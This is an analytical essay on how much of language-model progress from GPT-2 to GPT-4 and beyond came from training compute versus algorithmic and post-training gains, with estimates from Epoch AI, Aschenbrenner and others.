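A model can also pass part of a problem to other software. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. They ran each call and kept it only if the result made the following tokens easier to predict. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls.

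On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 14.8% with its tools switched off and 40.4% with them on. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. With the help of a separate question-answering system, Toolformer also beat GPT-3 at filling in missing facts, but it did worse than GPT-3 on three sets of general-knowledge questions. On one of them, TriviaQA, Toolformer scored 48.8% with a Wikipedia search, while GPT-3 scored 65.9% without one.

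Schick and colleagues gave the same training to models from the GPT-2 family. Those with at least 775 million parameters could make good use of the tools, so the full GPT-2 could have gained from a technique developed after its release.

Scaffolding is a program that calls a model many times and controls the model's inputs and actions. It might prompt the model for a plan, run the code the model writes, and return any error messages so the model can try again. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while Devin, a scaffolded system, solved 14% to 23%, according to Situational Awareness.

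### Converting the gains into training compute

To estimate the compute-equivalent gain of such techniques, Davidson and colleagues looked where possible for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. For example, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with chain-of-thought prompting beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM with an ordinary prompt on GSM-8K. Google trained both on the same number of tokens, so the larger model took about nine times the compute, and the gain was at least 9.

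Where no such pair existed, they estimated the gain from how scores rise with compute. For example, training a checking model on human judgements of every step in a solution, rather than only on whether the final answer is right, raised a mathematics score by 8 percentage points. Using 200 times the pre-training compute had raised the score by 20 points. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the technique is equivalent to using about 8 times the compute (200^(8/20)).

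The table shows some of their estimates. Training compute is a share of pre-training compute, and the last column compares the compute needed per answer with what the plain model needs.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on GSM-8K | None | Up to 10 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
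| GPT-3.5 with a scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| Checking model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on GSM-8K | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Minerva's extra training on scientific text | Over 67 on MATH, about 5 on GSM-8K | 10% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that most of the gains in the survey were equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 5 to 30. The one-time training never used more than about 10% of the compute used in pre-training, and often used less than 0.1%. These figures leave out human labour, which can be substantial. For example, training the step-by-step checker required 800,000 human judgements.

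### Why the gains are narrow and don't multiply

The range of 5 to 30 comes from tests on which a technique worked well. Researchers tend to publish their methods' best results, and Davidson and colleagues usually reported the highest gain they found on each test. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on arithmetic, but its translation tool brought no significant improvement.

The chain-of-thought estimate also depends on which models are compared. PaLM's largest version had too little training text for its size, so it was easier for a smaller model to beat. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, whose size and training text were probably better balanced, the gain was only 1.2 on MMLU and between 1.3 and 2 on six other tests. An eighth test gave no meaningful estimate because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

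A very large gain can simply mean that extra pre-training hardly helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues calculate a gain for InstructGPT of over 3,900 in contractors' preferences and over 130 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than an untuned model of the same size. If it still beat the largest GPT-3, that was because the largest GPT-3 did worse than the small untuned model, so the figure of 130 is a poor measure of how much tuning helped.

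Multiplying the gains from different techniques would give implausibly large totals. Chain of thought, Toolformer and the checking model have gains of at least 9, 20 and 26, and their product is about 4,700. That is close to the whole growth in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but nobody would expect those three additions to turn GPT-2 into GPT-4. The techniques can correct the same mistakes. If a calculator has already fixed an arithmetic error, for example, a checking model can't add to the gain by catching it. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns for this reason, but found few studies that measured techniques both separately and together.

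### Aschenbrenner's “unhobbling”

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner explains his term "unhobbling" by comparing an early language model to a person who must answer a hard math problem with the first thing that comes to mind. With scratch paper, the person could solve many more problems without knowing any more math.

His list of unhobbling gains includes human feedback, chain of thought, tools, scaffolding and longer context. Context is the amount of text a model can read at once, and it grew from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 to 32,000 for GPT-4 at release. He leaves all of these gains off the effective-compute scale because they are hard to convert into compute and they change what people can use a model for. A chatbot that can edit files and run programs can do jobs that a larger chatbot without those tools can't. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about scaffolding: a model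 can't run code without software to run it, however much pre-training it has had.

Aschenbrenner still judges the gains from post-training and prompting to be roughly as large as those from compute or from more efficient algorithms. He is judging usefulness, and part of his evidence is the survey's range of 5 to 30, which applies only to particular tests. The idea that these methods release hidden ability fits GPT-4's exam results well. It fits other cases less well, because a search engine supplies facts the model never learned, and Minerva's extra training taught it more mathematics.

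### Reasoning models and the compute spent on answers

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to produce long chains of thought, so users no longer had to prompt for them. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the value of this change in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025).

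One study fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute would be needed to match o1's score. Dividing that estimate by the compute used to train GPT-4o, the assumed base model for o1, gave a roughly ninefold gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Across several models and tests, including two sets of competition mathematics problems, the estimates ranged from no gain to a 100-fold gain, with a central value of about tenfold. The extra training probably took less than 20% of the compute used to train the original model.

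The estimate is rough because it relies on few models and on guesses about which ones share the same pre-training. It may also be too low, because OpenAI's larger models used better methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates how much of their improvement came from compute. The gain varied by subject. Reasoning models showed little or no improvement on about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined, and barely any at creative writing or at working out where a photograph was taken.

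Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they use much more compute to answer each question. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended-thinking setting multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg compared the versions and attributed roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the new training and half to extended thinking. In a tenfold gain, each would contribute a factor of about 3. Even the half they attribute to training includes some benefit from longer answers, because the new model wrote more than the old one even with extended thinking off.

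Using more compute to produce answers can replace using more compute in training. A 2021 study of the board game Hex, cited in Situational Awareness, found that about 16 times more compute during play helped as much as ten times more in training. A compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, so it can make a method look more efficient when part of its advantage comes from using more compute for every answer.

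How much this extra compute matters depends on how many answers people want. A model the size of GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations to write 100 tokens, or 2.8 × 10¹⁵ with a scaffold that uses 80 times as much. Running the scaffold on HumanEval's 164 problems would take negligible compute compared with training. A company serving the public with the scaffold would use as much compute as GPT-3's training run after about 110 million answers.

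## What share of the jump came from compute and what share from algorithms?

Compute probably accounts for between two thirds and four fifths of the growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and better pre-training methods and data for the rest. These shares are on a logarithmic scale and leave out post-training. Researchers broadly agree on how much compute grew, but disagree about how fast methods improved after 2019 and how to interpret the shares.

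### Aschenbrenner's accounting

In Situational Awareness, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner estimates that compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude and algorithmic efficiency by 1 to 2. These add up to 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and compute accounts for 64% to 80% of that total.

His upper figure for algorithms comes from extending a trend of half an order of magnitude a year over four years. For the lower figure, he assumes that GPT-3 was simply a larger GPT-2. Because OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022, that leaves only about two years of progress, worth 1 order of magnitude. The assumption about GPT-3 is nearly right, although Brown and colleagues filtered its web text and gave half its layers a narrower form of attention.

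Aschenbrenner also argues from prices. At launch, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3, and $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written for GPT-4. The cost of producing a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which under the Chinchilla law should grow with the square root of effective compute. If the price stayed flat, better methods must have offset the growth in parameters, which is half the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. He calls this calculation naive and offers it only as an illustration.

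By available estimates, GPT-4 took about 67 times GPT-3's compute. If compute and better methods contributed equally, better methods supplied another factor of 67 in the 27 months between GPT-3's publication and the end of GPT-4's training. That implies an implausible 6.5-fold improvement a year, twice the rate Aschenbrenner uses elsewhere.

A simpler explanation for a flat price is that GPT-3 was too large for its compute, so its successor didn't need many more parameters. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an ordinary transformer with GPT-4's compute should have about 450 billion parameters, 2.6 times as many as GPT-3. The A100 chip has 2.5 times the peak speed of the V100. If an hour on either chip cost the same, OpenAI could have served such a model at GPT-3's launch price with no new method except a better balance between parameters and training text. Ho and colleagues estimate the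 gain from that rebalancing at about 4-fold for a run of PaLM's size, far below 67-fold.

Later price data are more useful when researchers correct for such effects. *Price of Progress*, a 2025 study quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looked only at open models to limit the effect of competition, then divided out the fall in hardware prices. It estimates that efficiency improved about 3-fold a year. The rate probably varies by task, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices for equal performance fell faster for some tasks than for others.

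### Dividing the fall in perplexity

Ho and colleagues divide the gains between compute and algorithms in two ways. The simpler way multiplies their estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2014 by a roughly million-fold growth in compute. Compute accounts for 58% of the product on a logarithmic scale.

The other method divides the fall in perplexity using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. A rule is needed because the credit can depend on which change comes first. Suppose more compute alone would cut a model's perplexity from 50 to 30, better algorithms alone would cut it to 40, and both together would cut it to 24. Compute would then get credit for 20 points if it came first, but 16 if it came second.

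| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to methods |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 20 points (50 to 30) | 6 points (30 to 24) |
| Methods first | 16 points (40 to 24) | 10 points (50 to 40) |
| Average, the Shapley value | 18 points, 69% | 8 points, 31% |

Whichever change comes second has less perplexity left to remove, so compute's share is 77% if it comes first and 62% if it comes second. The Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders. In this example, the order matters only because credit is measured in perplexity points. Compute always multiplies perplexity by 0.6 and methods always multiply it by 0.8, so on a logarithmic scale compute's share is 70% in either order.

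Ho and colleagues use four factors: the number of parameters, the amount of text, how efficiently models use their parameters, and how efficiently they use the text. The table combines the first two into one share and the last two into another, for some of the pairs of models in their preprint.

| From | To | Compute and data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
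| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer, 2018 | Gopher | 87% | 13% |

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that compute and data produced 60% to 95% of the gains in performance and algorithms 5% to 40%. The 40% figure is for progress that ended three years before GPT-2. For pairs of models in which the earlier one is a transformer, as GPT-2 is, the share from algorithms is 5% to 13%. But these pairs span at most three years, during which compute grew unusually fast, and none of them includes GPT-4. The shares also depend on the fitted formula, which may misjudge how much extra training text helps.

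The share of the gain that came from algorithms fell over time in this analysis. Ho and colleagues think this is most likely because spending on compute accelerated, since they found no slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer appeared.

### Shares for GPT-2 to GPT-4

A 5,000-fold increase in compute is 3.7 orders of magnitude. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold a year, close to the central historical estimate, it grew 89-fold, or 1.9 orders of magnitude, in the 49 months between the two releases. Compute's share is then 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 1.9), or 66%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest estimates of the growth in compute, 3.3 and 4.5 orders of magnitude.

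| Assumed gain in efficiency | Total gain | Orders of magnitude | Compute's share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold a year, from Patel and Han's small transformers | 6-fold | 0.8 | 82% | 80% to 85% |
| About 10-fold in all, from the ablation experiments | 10-fold | 1.0 | 79% | 77% to 82% |
| 3-fold a year, from the historical record | 89-fold | 1.9 | 66% | 63% to 70% |
| 10-fold a year, a guess for recent models | 12,000-fold | 4.1 | 47% | 45% to 52% |

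The uncertainty about efficiency affects the answer much more than the uncertainty about compute.

The 10-fold total comes from the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. Their full gain is a factor of 3,360, which includes 352 for replacing the LSTM with the transformer. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so that replacement can't explain why GPT-4 was better. Dividing out the 352 leaves a factor of about 10, from rebalancing and a few smaller changes. Including the team's rough factor of 3 for better data would raise the total to nearly 30 and lower compute's share to 72%.

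The historical rate of 3-fold a year, by contrast, overstates algorithmic progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because it averages over a period that includes the switch to the transformer, which GPT-2 already used. Ho and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the total gain to that switch, on a logarithmic scale. Removing a fifth from the 1.9 orders of magnitude credited to algorithms would raise compute's share from 66% to 70%.

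The rate of 10-fold a year is Anson Ho's best guess in an essay for Epoch AI, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. It is a poor guide to the years before GPT-4, since it describes recent models and includes post-training. Ho points out that at that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. He finds that hard to explain by the models' design alone, because their algorithms don't look very different.

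The other rates leave out most or all of the gains from post-training. If post-training helped as much as a further 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, as it did on tests where such techniques worked well, compute's share in the 3-fold case would fall from 66% to between 52% and 58%. Aschenbrenner suggests that algorithmic progress of every kind, including unhobbling, may account for most of the gains.

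### A similar split among later models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate the split from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They use scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fit this formula:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

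Here *y* is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The period effect measures progress shared by all developers, and the developer effect measures the contribution of a company's own methods and data. Dividing either effect by 0.79 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5.

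Over the same period, the compute used for the top-scoring models grew almost 5,000-fold by their count. When compute is compared only with shared algorithmic progress, it accounts for 81% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. In their full breakdown, compute accounts for 77% of the first top-scoring model's performance and 88% of the last one's.

The analysis probably overstates the growth in compute. The first top model it uses is Meta's Llama 2 70B, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same period and had trained it with far more compute. A higher starting figure for compute would leave a larger share of the gain to algorithms.

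Mertens and colleagues also found that, among the main developers, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after accounting for release period and developer. An average rate of progress may therefore be a poor description of the change between a single pair of models such as GPT-2 and GPT-4.

### GPT-3's compute, five years later

Comparing old and new models trained with similar compute gives a more direct check. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training took a little over 210,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At 30% to 50% of the H100's peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, that comes to between 2 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²³ FLOP, similar to the 3.14 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3.

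GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU. The newer model scored 80.4% at its lowest reasoning effort and 85.3% at its highest, close to GPT-4's 86.4%.

OpenAI used the compute very differently in the new model, a mixture of experts that applies only 3.6 billion parameters to each token, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. At that size, GPT-3's training compute is enough for about 14 trillion tokens, 48 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

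To turn this into a yearly rate, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's earlier models, which don't reason before answering, and estimated that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year. If the same rates held from GPT-2 to GPT-4, compute would account for 56% to 75% of the jump.

That probably overstates pre-training's contribution. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason before answering, and the model does some reasoning even at its lowest setting. OpenAI also concentrated the training data on science, coding and general knowledge, which suits MMLU. It found that the model's small size limited its performance on harder science questions. Also, almost half of the time between the two models came after GPT-4's release.

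### Retraining GPT-2

Another check is to compare the cost of reaching GPT-2's performance then and now. Karpathy's open-source project nanochat has a contest to train a model that matches GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, as quickly as possible on one machine with eight H100s. In January 2026 Karpathy beat that score in 3.04 hours for about $73, compared with $43,000 for the original GPT-2. He puts the fall in cost at 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, in a summary quoted by Willison.

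In nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy attributes the saving to better chips, software, algorithms and data. nanochat's *Leaderboard* also gives the training compute, so we can work out how much of the saving came from cheaper operations and how much from using fewer of them.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10²¹ | 4.33 × 10¹⁹ | 92-fold |
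| Operations per dollar | 9.3 × 10¹⁶ | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ | 6.4-fold |
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, better methods and data account for 71% of the saving and cheaper computation for 29%. If GPT-2 took only 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, the lower of the two usual estimates, methods and data account for a 32-fold saving, just over half of the total on that scale.

These savings imply that efficiency improved by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 a year. At that rate, compute would account for 76% to 81% of the gain over the 49 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in line with the ablation experiments.

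Part of the saving may reflect how OpenAI trained GPT-2. Its estimated compute implies that it processed about 440 billion tokens, most of them repeats of the same text, compared with 8.8 billion for the January model. The January model's training text also came from a collection selected for educational content, which may suit the tests in CORE.

The record time has kept falling. In early March 2026 a new dataset cut it from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, after Karpathy had tried several others without success. Days later he reached 1.80 hours with changes an AI system found by running its own experiments on a smaller model. RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automatically generated summary, lists a record of 1.65 hours from 14 March.

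Shorter training times don't always mean fewer operations, though. One record came from switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which made each training step slightly worse but much faster. Small differences may also be due to chance, since seven identical runs scored between 0.251 and 0.268 against a target of 0.2565.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

A retrained GPT-2 can't benefit from methods that help only large models, and such methods also make every share calculated so far ambiguous.

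The Chinchilla rebalancing shows the difficulty of separating the two shares. Ho and colleagues estimate that it is equivalent to a 1.75-fold increase in compute for a training run of GPT-2's size and a 4-fold increase for one of PaLM's size, which used about 600 times as much compute. Moving from an unbalanced run of GPT-2's size to a balanced run of PaLM's size therefore increases effective compute by 3.4 orders of magnitude.

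| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalance first | 3.2 orders of magnitude | 0.2, or 7% |
| Increase compute first | 2.8 orders of magnitude | 0.6, or 18% |

A logarithmic scale removed the effect of order in the perplexity example, but it doesn't here, because the value of rebalancing depends on the size of the run. The Shapley value would give rebalancing 12%, but that is only a convention for dividing a gain that needed both changes.

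The choice of reference method can matter even more. If we measured progress against the LSTM, the transformer's growing advantage would add 1.2 orders of magnitude of apparent algorithmic progress between GPT-2 and GPT-4, based on the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues found. Compute's share would then fall from 79% to 63%. GPT-2's own design is the better reference for measuring what later methods added.

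Compute also affects which methods developers find and use. Anson Ho suggests that human feedback and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones, so developers need a lot of compute to learn which ideas work.

We can still ask how much of the gain would be lost without one of the changes. In the rebalancing example, a run of PaLM's size without rebalancing would fall short by 0.6 orders of magnitude, and a balanced run of GPT-2's size would fall short by 3.2. The two losses add up to 3.8, more than the whole gain of 3.4, so they can't both be shares of it.

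## Have compute and efficiency kept growing since GPT-4?

Compute and efficiency have both kept growing, but the models trained with the most compute are no longer always the best. By mid-2025 the largest known training run took about 24 times GPT-4's compute, not far below the earlier trend. Many of the best models used far less, because developers had found that post-training improved models more for the same compute. Estimates of recent efficiency growth range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and the highest estimates measure how little compute developers need to match an existing model.

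### The largest training runs

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). The table gives estimates for some of the largest runs, mostly from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Hardware and duration |
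| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | Hardware and test scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | Parameters and tokens |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | Hardware and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 | Test scores |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | Vague company statements |

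The training compute of the largest run grew 5-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok-3, the same as the long-term rate. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, which came five months after Grok-3, it grew 3.9-fold a year. For almost two years, no model on the list with a compute estimate used more than 2.4 times GPT-4's compute, and then Grok-3 used nine times as much as the previous largest run.

The figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimates that it used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Estimates from test scores are often wrong by a factor of two and sometimes five, so the two figures are compatible. tmychow also fitted a curve to the scores of eight Llama 3 models of different sizes, which Meta released within eight months and probably trained with similar methods. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the curve predicted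 for ten times GPT-4's compute, so larger pre-training runs were still improving models at the expected rate.

The two-year pause happened partly because few companies had enough chips in one place. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had the compute GPT-4.5 needed, so OpenAI split the run across several. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis as probably the only single site large enough for runs approaching 10²⁷ FLOP. Other companies would have had to connect several sites, which is less efficient.

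### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before. It broke that pattern in August 2025 with GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024.

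Until then, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Reinforcement learning on problems made post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that it let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its round-number example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, a developer using the new methods could match it by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

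That explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but it could also have produced a stronger model by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more compute per experiment, and the training problems take time to design and collect. Anthropic's models were ahead at programming, and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. This account is an inference from outside the company, though it fits what is known about the resources post-training requires.

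The saving can't be repeated indefinitely. By one estimate, the compute used for reasoning training is growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to the run's total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected the next flagship model, GPT-6, to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

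### Compute moves to experiments and answers

A company's final training runs now account for a small part of the compute it uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on released models with their total spending on compute for research and development.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
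|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. The two Chinese companies disclosed their totals when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, but the cost of each run is an estimate. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending. Even so, OpenAI's training budget could have paid for a much larger run than any it made.

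Companies also need compute to serve their users. OpenAI's total capacity grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The largest known training run grew only tenfold over the same period. In 2024 OpenAI used more than half of its compute for research and training, but by 2025 about half went to answering users.

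Chips' ability to run AI models is also growing faster than their arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 analysis in which the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a model depends heavily on how quickly chips can fetch data from memory and exchange it, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

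### What is known about the models of 2026

Outsiders know little about the compute behind the newest models, and Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. In a May filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus 2 data centre. The independent tracker *GPT 6* dates the pre-training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to roughly January to July 2026, but gives no compute figure.

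On a rough estimate, GPT-6 Astra's training compute was probably below the old trend of 5-fold growth a year. Continuing that trend from GPT-4's release would have required 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. To reach that, OpenAI would have needed about 60% of its end-2025 chips for six months, running at 35% of their peak speed. A tenth of those chips would have supplied about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, which is 45 times GPT-4's compute and nearly twice Grok 4's. OpenAI added chips during the year, and 8-bit arithmetic could have roughly doubled their speed, but it also needed chips to serve about a billion users.

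### Estimates of recent efficiency growth

The historical estimate of about 3-fold a year covers models up to 2023. Researchers have since made similar estimates using newer models and test scores instead of perplexity, and most have found faster progress. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Anson Ho collected this and other estimates in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI.

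| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main fit | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, ordinary regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | – |
| MIRI, weighted mean | about 60-fold | – |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges don't all mean the same thing. The main fit's range mostly reflects differences between families of models, while Ho's is an 80% interval based on judgement, which Ho says might change from day to day.

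Scher picks a capability level, such as a score of 40 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. He lists the models that reach this score in order of release and keeps each one that took less training compute than any before it. A straight line fitted to these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach that level. If the first model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and one released two years later took a record low of 8 × 10²², the compute needed fell 250-fold in two years, or about 16-fold a year.

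Repeating this at many capability levels gives many slopes, and the overall estimate depends on how they are combined. Suppose three levels show gains of 3-fold, 16-fold and 1,000-fold a year. The median is 16, but the mean on a logarithmic scale is 36 because the steepest slope pulls it up. Scher's weighted mean also depends on personal judgements about which levels deserve more weight. Scher expects a gain of about 20-fold over the coming year, rather than 16-fold or 60-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

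### Why short lines give absurd rates

A trend line fitted to only a few models can have almost any slope. At one capability level in Scher's data, the estimated efficiency gain is 30,000-fold a year. Ho describes a more extreme case, in which OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A five-fold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

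Methods didn't improve that fast in July 2025. OpenAI had chosen to rely more than the other company on post-training a smaller model. Errors in the compute estimates also distort comparisons over short periods. If one estimate is wrong by a factor of 2.2, which is the average error for figures inferred from test scores, a comparison over one month turns it into a false gain of about 13,000-fold a year. Over two years, the same error changes the yearly rate by a factor of only 1.5.

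The statistical models use more of the data and are less affected by this, but they depend on an assumption about how compute, time and capability are related. All the methods also lack good figures for post-training compute. If developers use more compute on post-training each year and the estimates leave it out, some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from the extra compute.

### Why catching up is faster than moving ahead

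Scher's figures measure catch-up progress, which is how much less compute is needed each year to match a capability that some model already has. A company trying to build the world's best model needs methods that improve its largest training run, and those may advance more slowly.

The company that first reaches a level of capability has no stronger model to copy. It has to find out what works, and its first success rarely uses as little compute as possible. Followers learn from its publications, study its model's behaviour or train on the model's outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A follower might in this way match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

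Developers of small models can also train them specifically for the most commonly reported tests. Ho suspects this inflates the measured rate only slightly, since models that improve on tests usually improve on other tasks too.

Efficiency could be growing faster at the frontier than catch-up estimates suggest. These estimates track the smaller and smaller runs needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so a method that helps mainly in large runs might help far more at the frontier than in the runs they measure. However, the evidence for distillation and imitation is more direct, and both can make catch-up rates of 16- or 60-fold a poor guide to the frontier.

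GPT-4 provides a check on these rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost matched GPT-4's MMLU score with about 50 to 100 times less training compute, which implies that efficiency grew 5- to 7-fold a year between the two releases, on a test that suits the newer model. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, a developer in December 2026 could match GPT-4 with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, the usual estimate of GPT-2's training compute. At 3-fold a year, it would take 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 took. A rate between these two seems the most defensible for catching up to an existing model, and progress at the frontier may well have been slower.

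### Text and training problems

The supply of text limits pre-training only if developers are selective about what they use. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a balanced run of Grok 4's size needs about 35 trillion tokens. Mohri and colleagues considered a raw web crawl of 240 trillion tokens, which would support a run of about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 50 times the size of Grok 4's. But if developers kept only a tenth of it after filtering, the text would run out at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which xAI has already passed. Developers at this scale must therefore repeat text, filter less strictly, add other sources or generate more with models.

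Reinforcement learning requires different data, namely tasks in software environments that can automatically score a model's attempts. People have to build most of these environments, and the tasks have to be hard enough to teach the model something. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments.

### Money and chips

The cost of the largest runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates account for the 5-fold yearly growth in compute.

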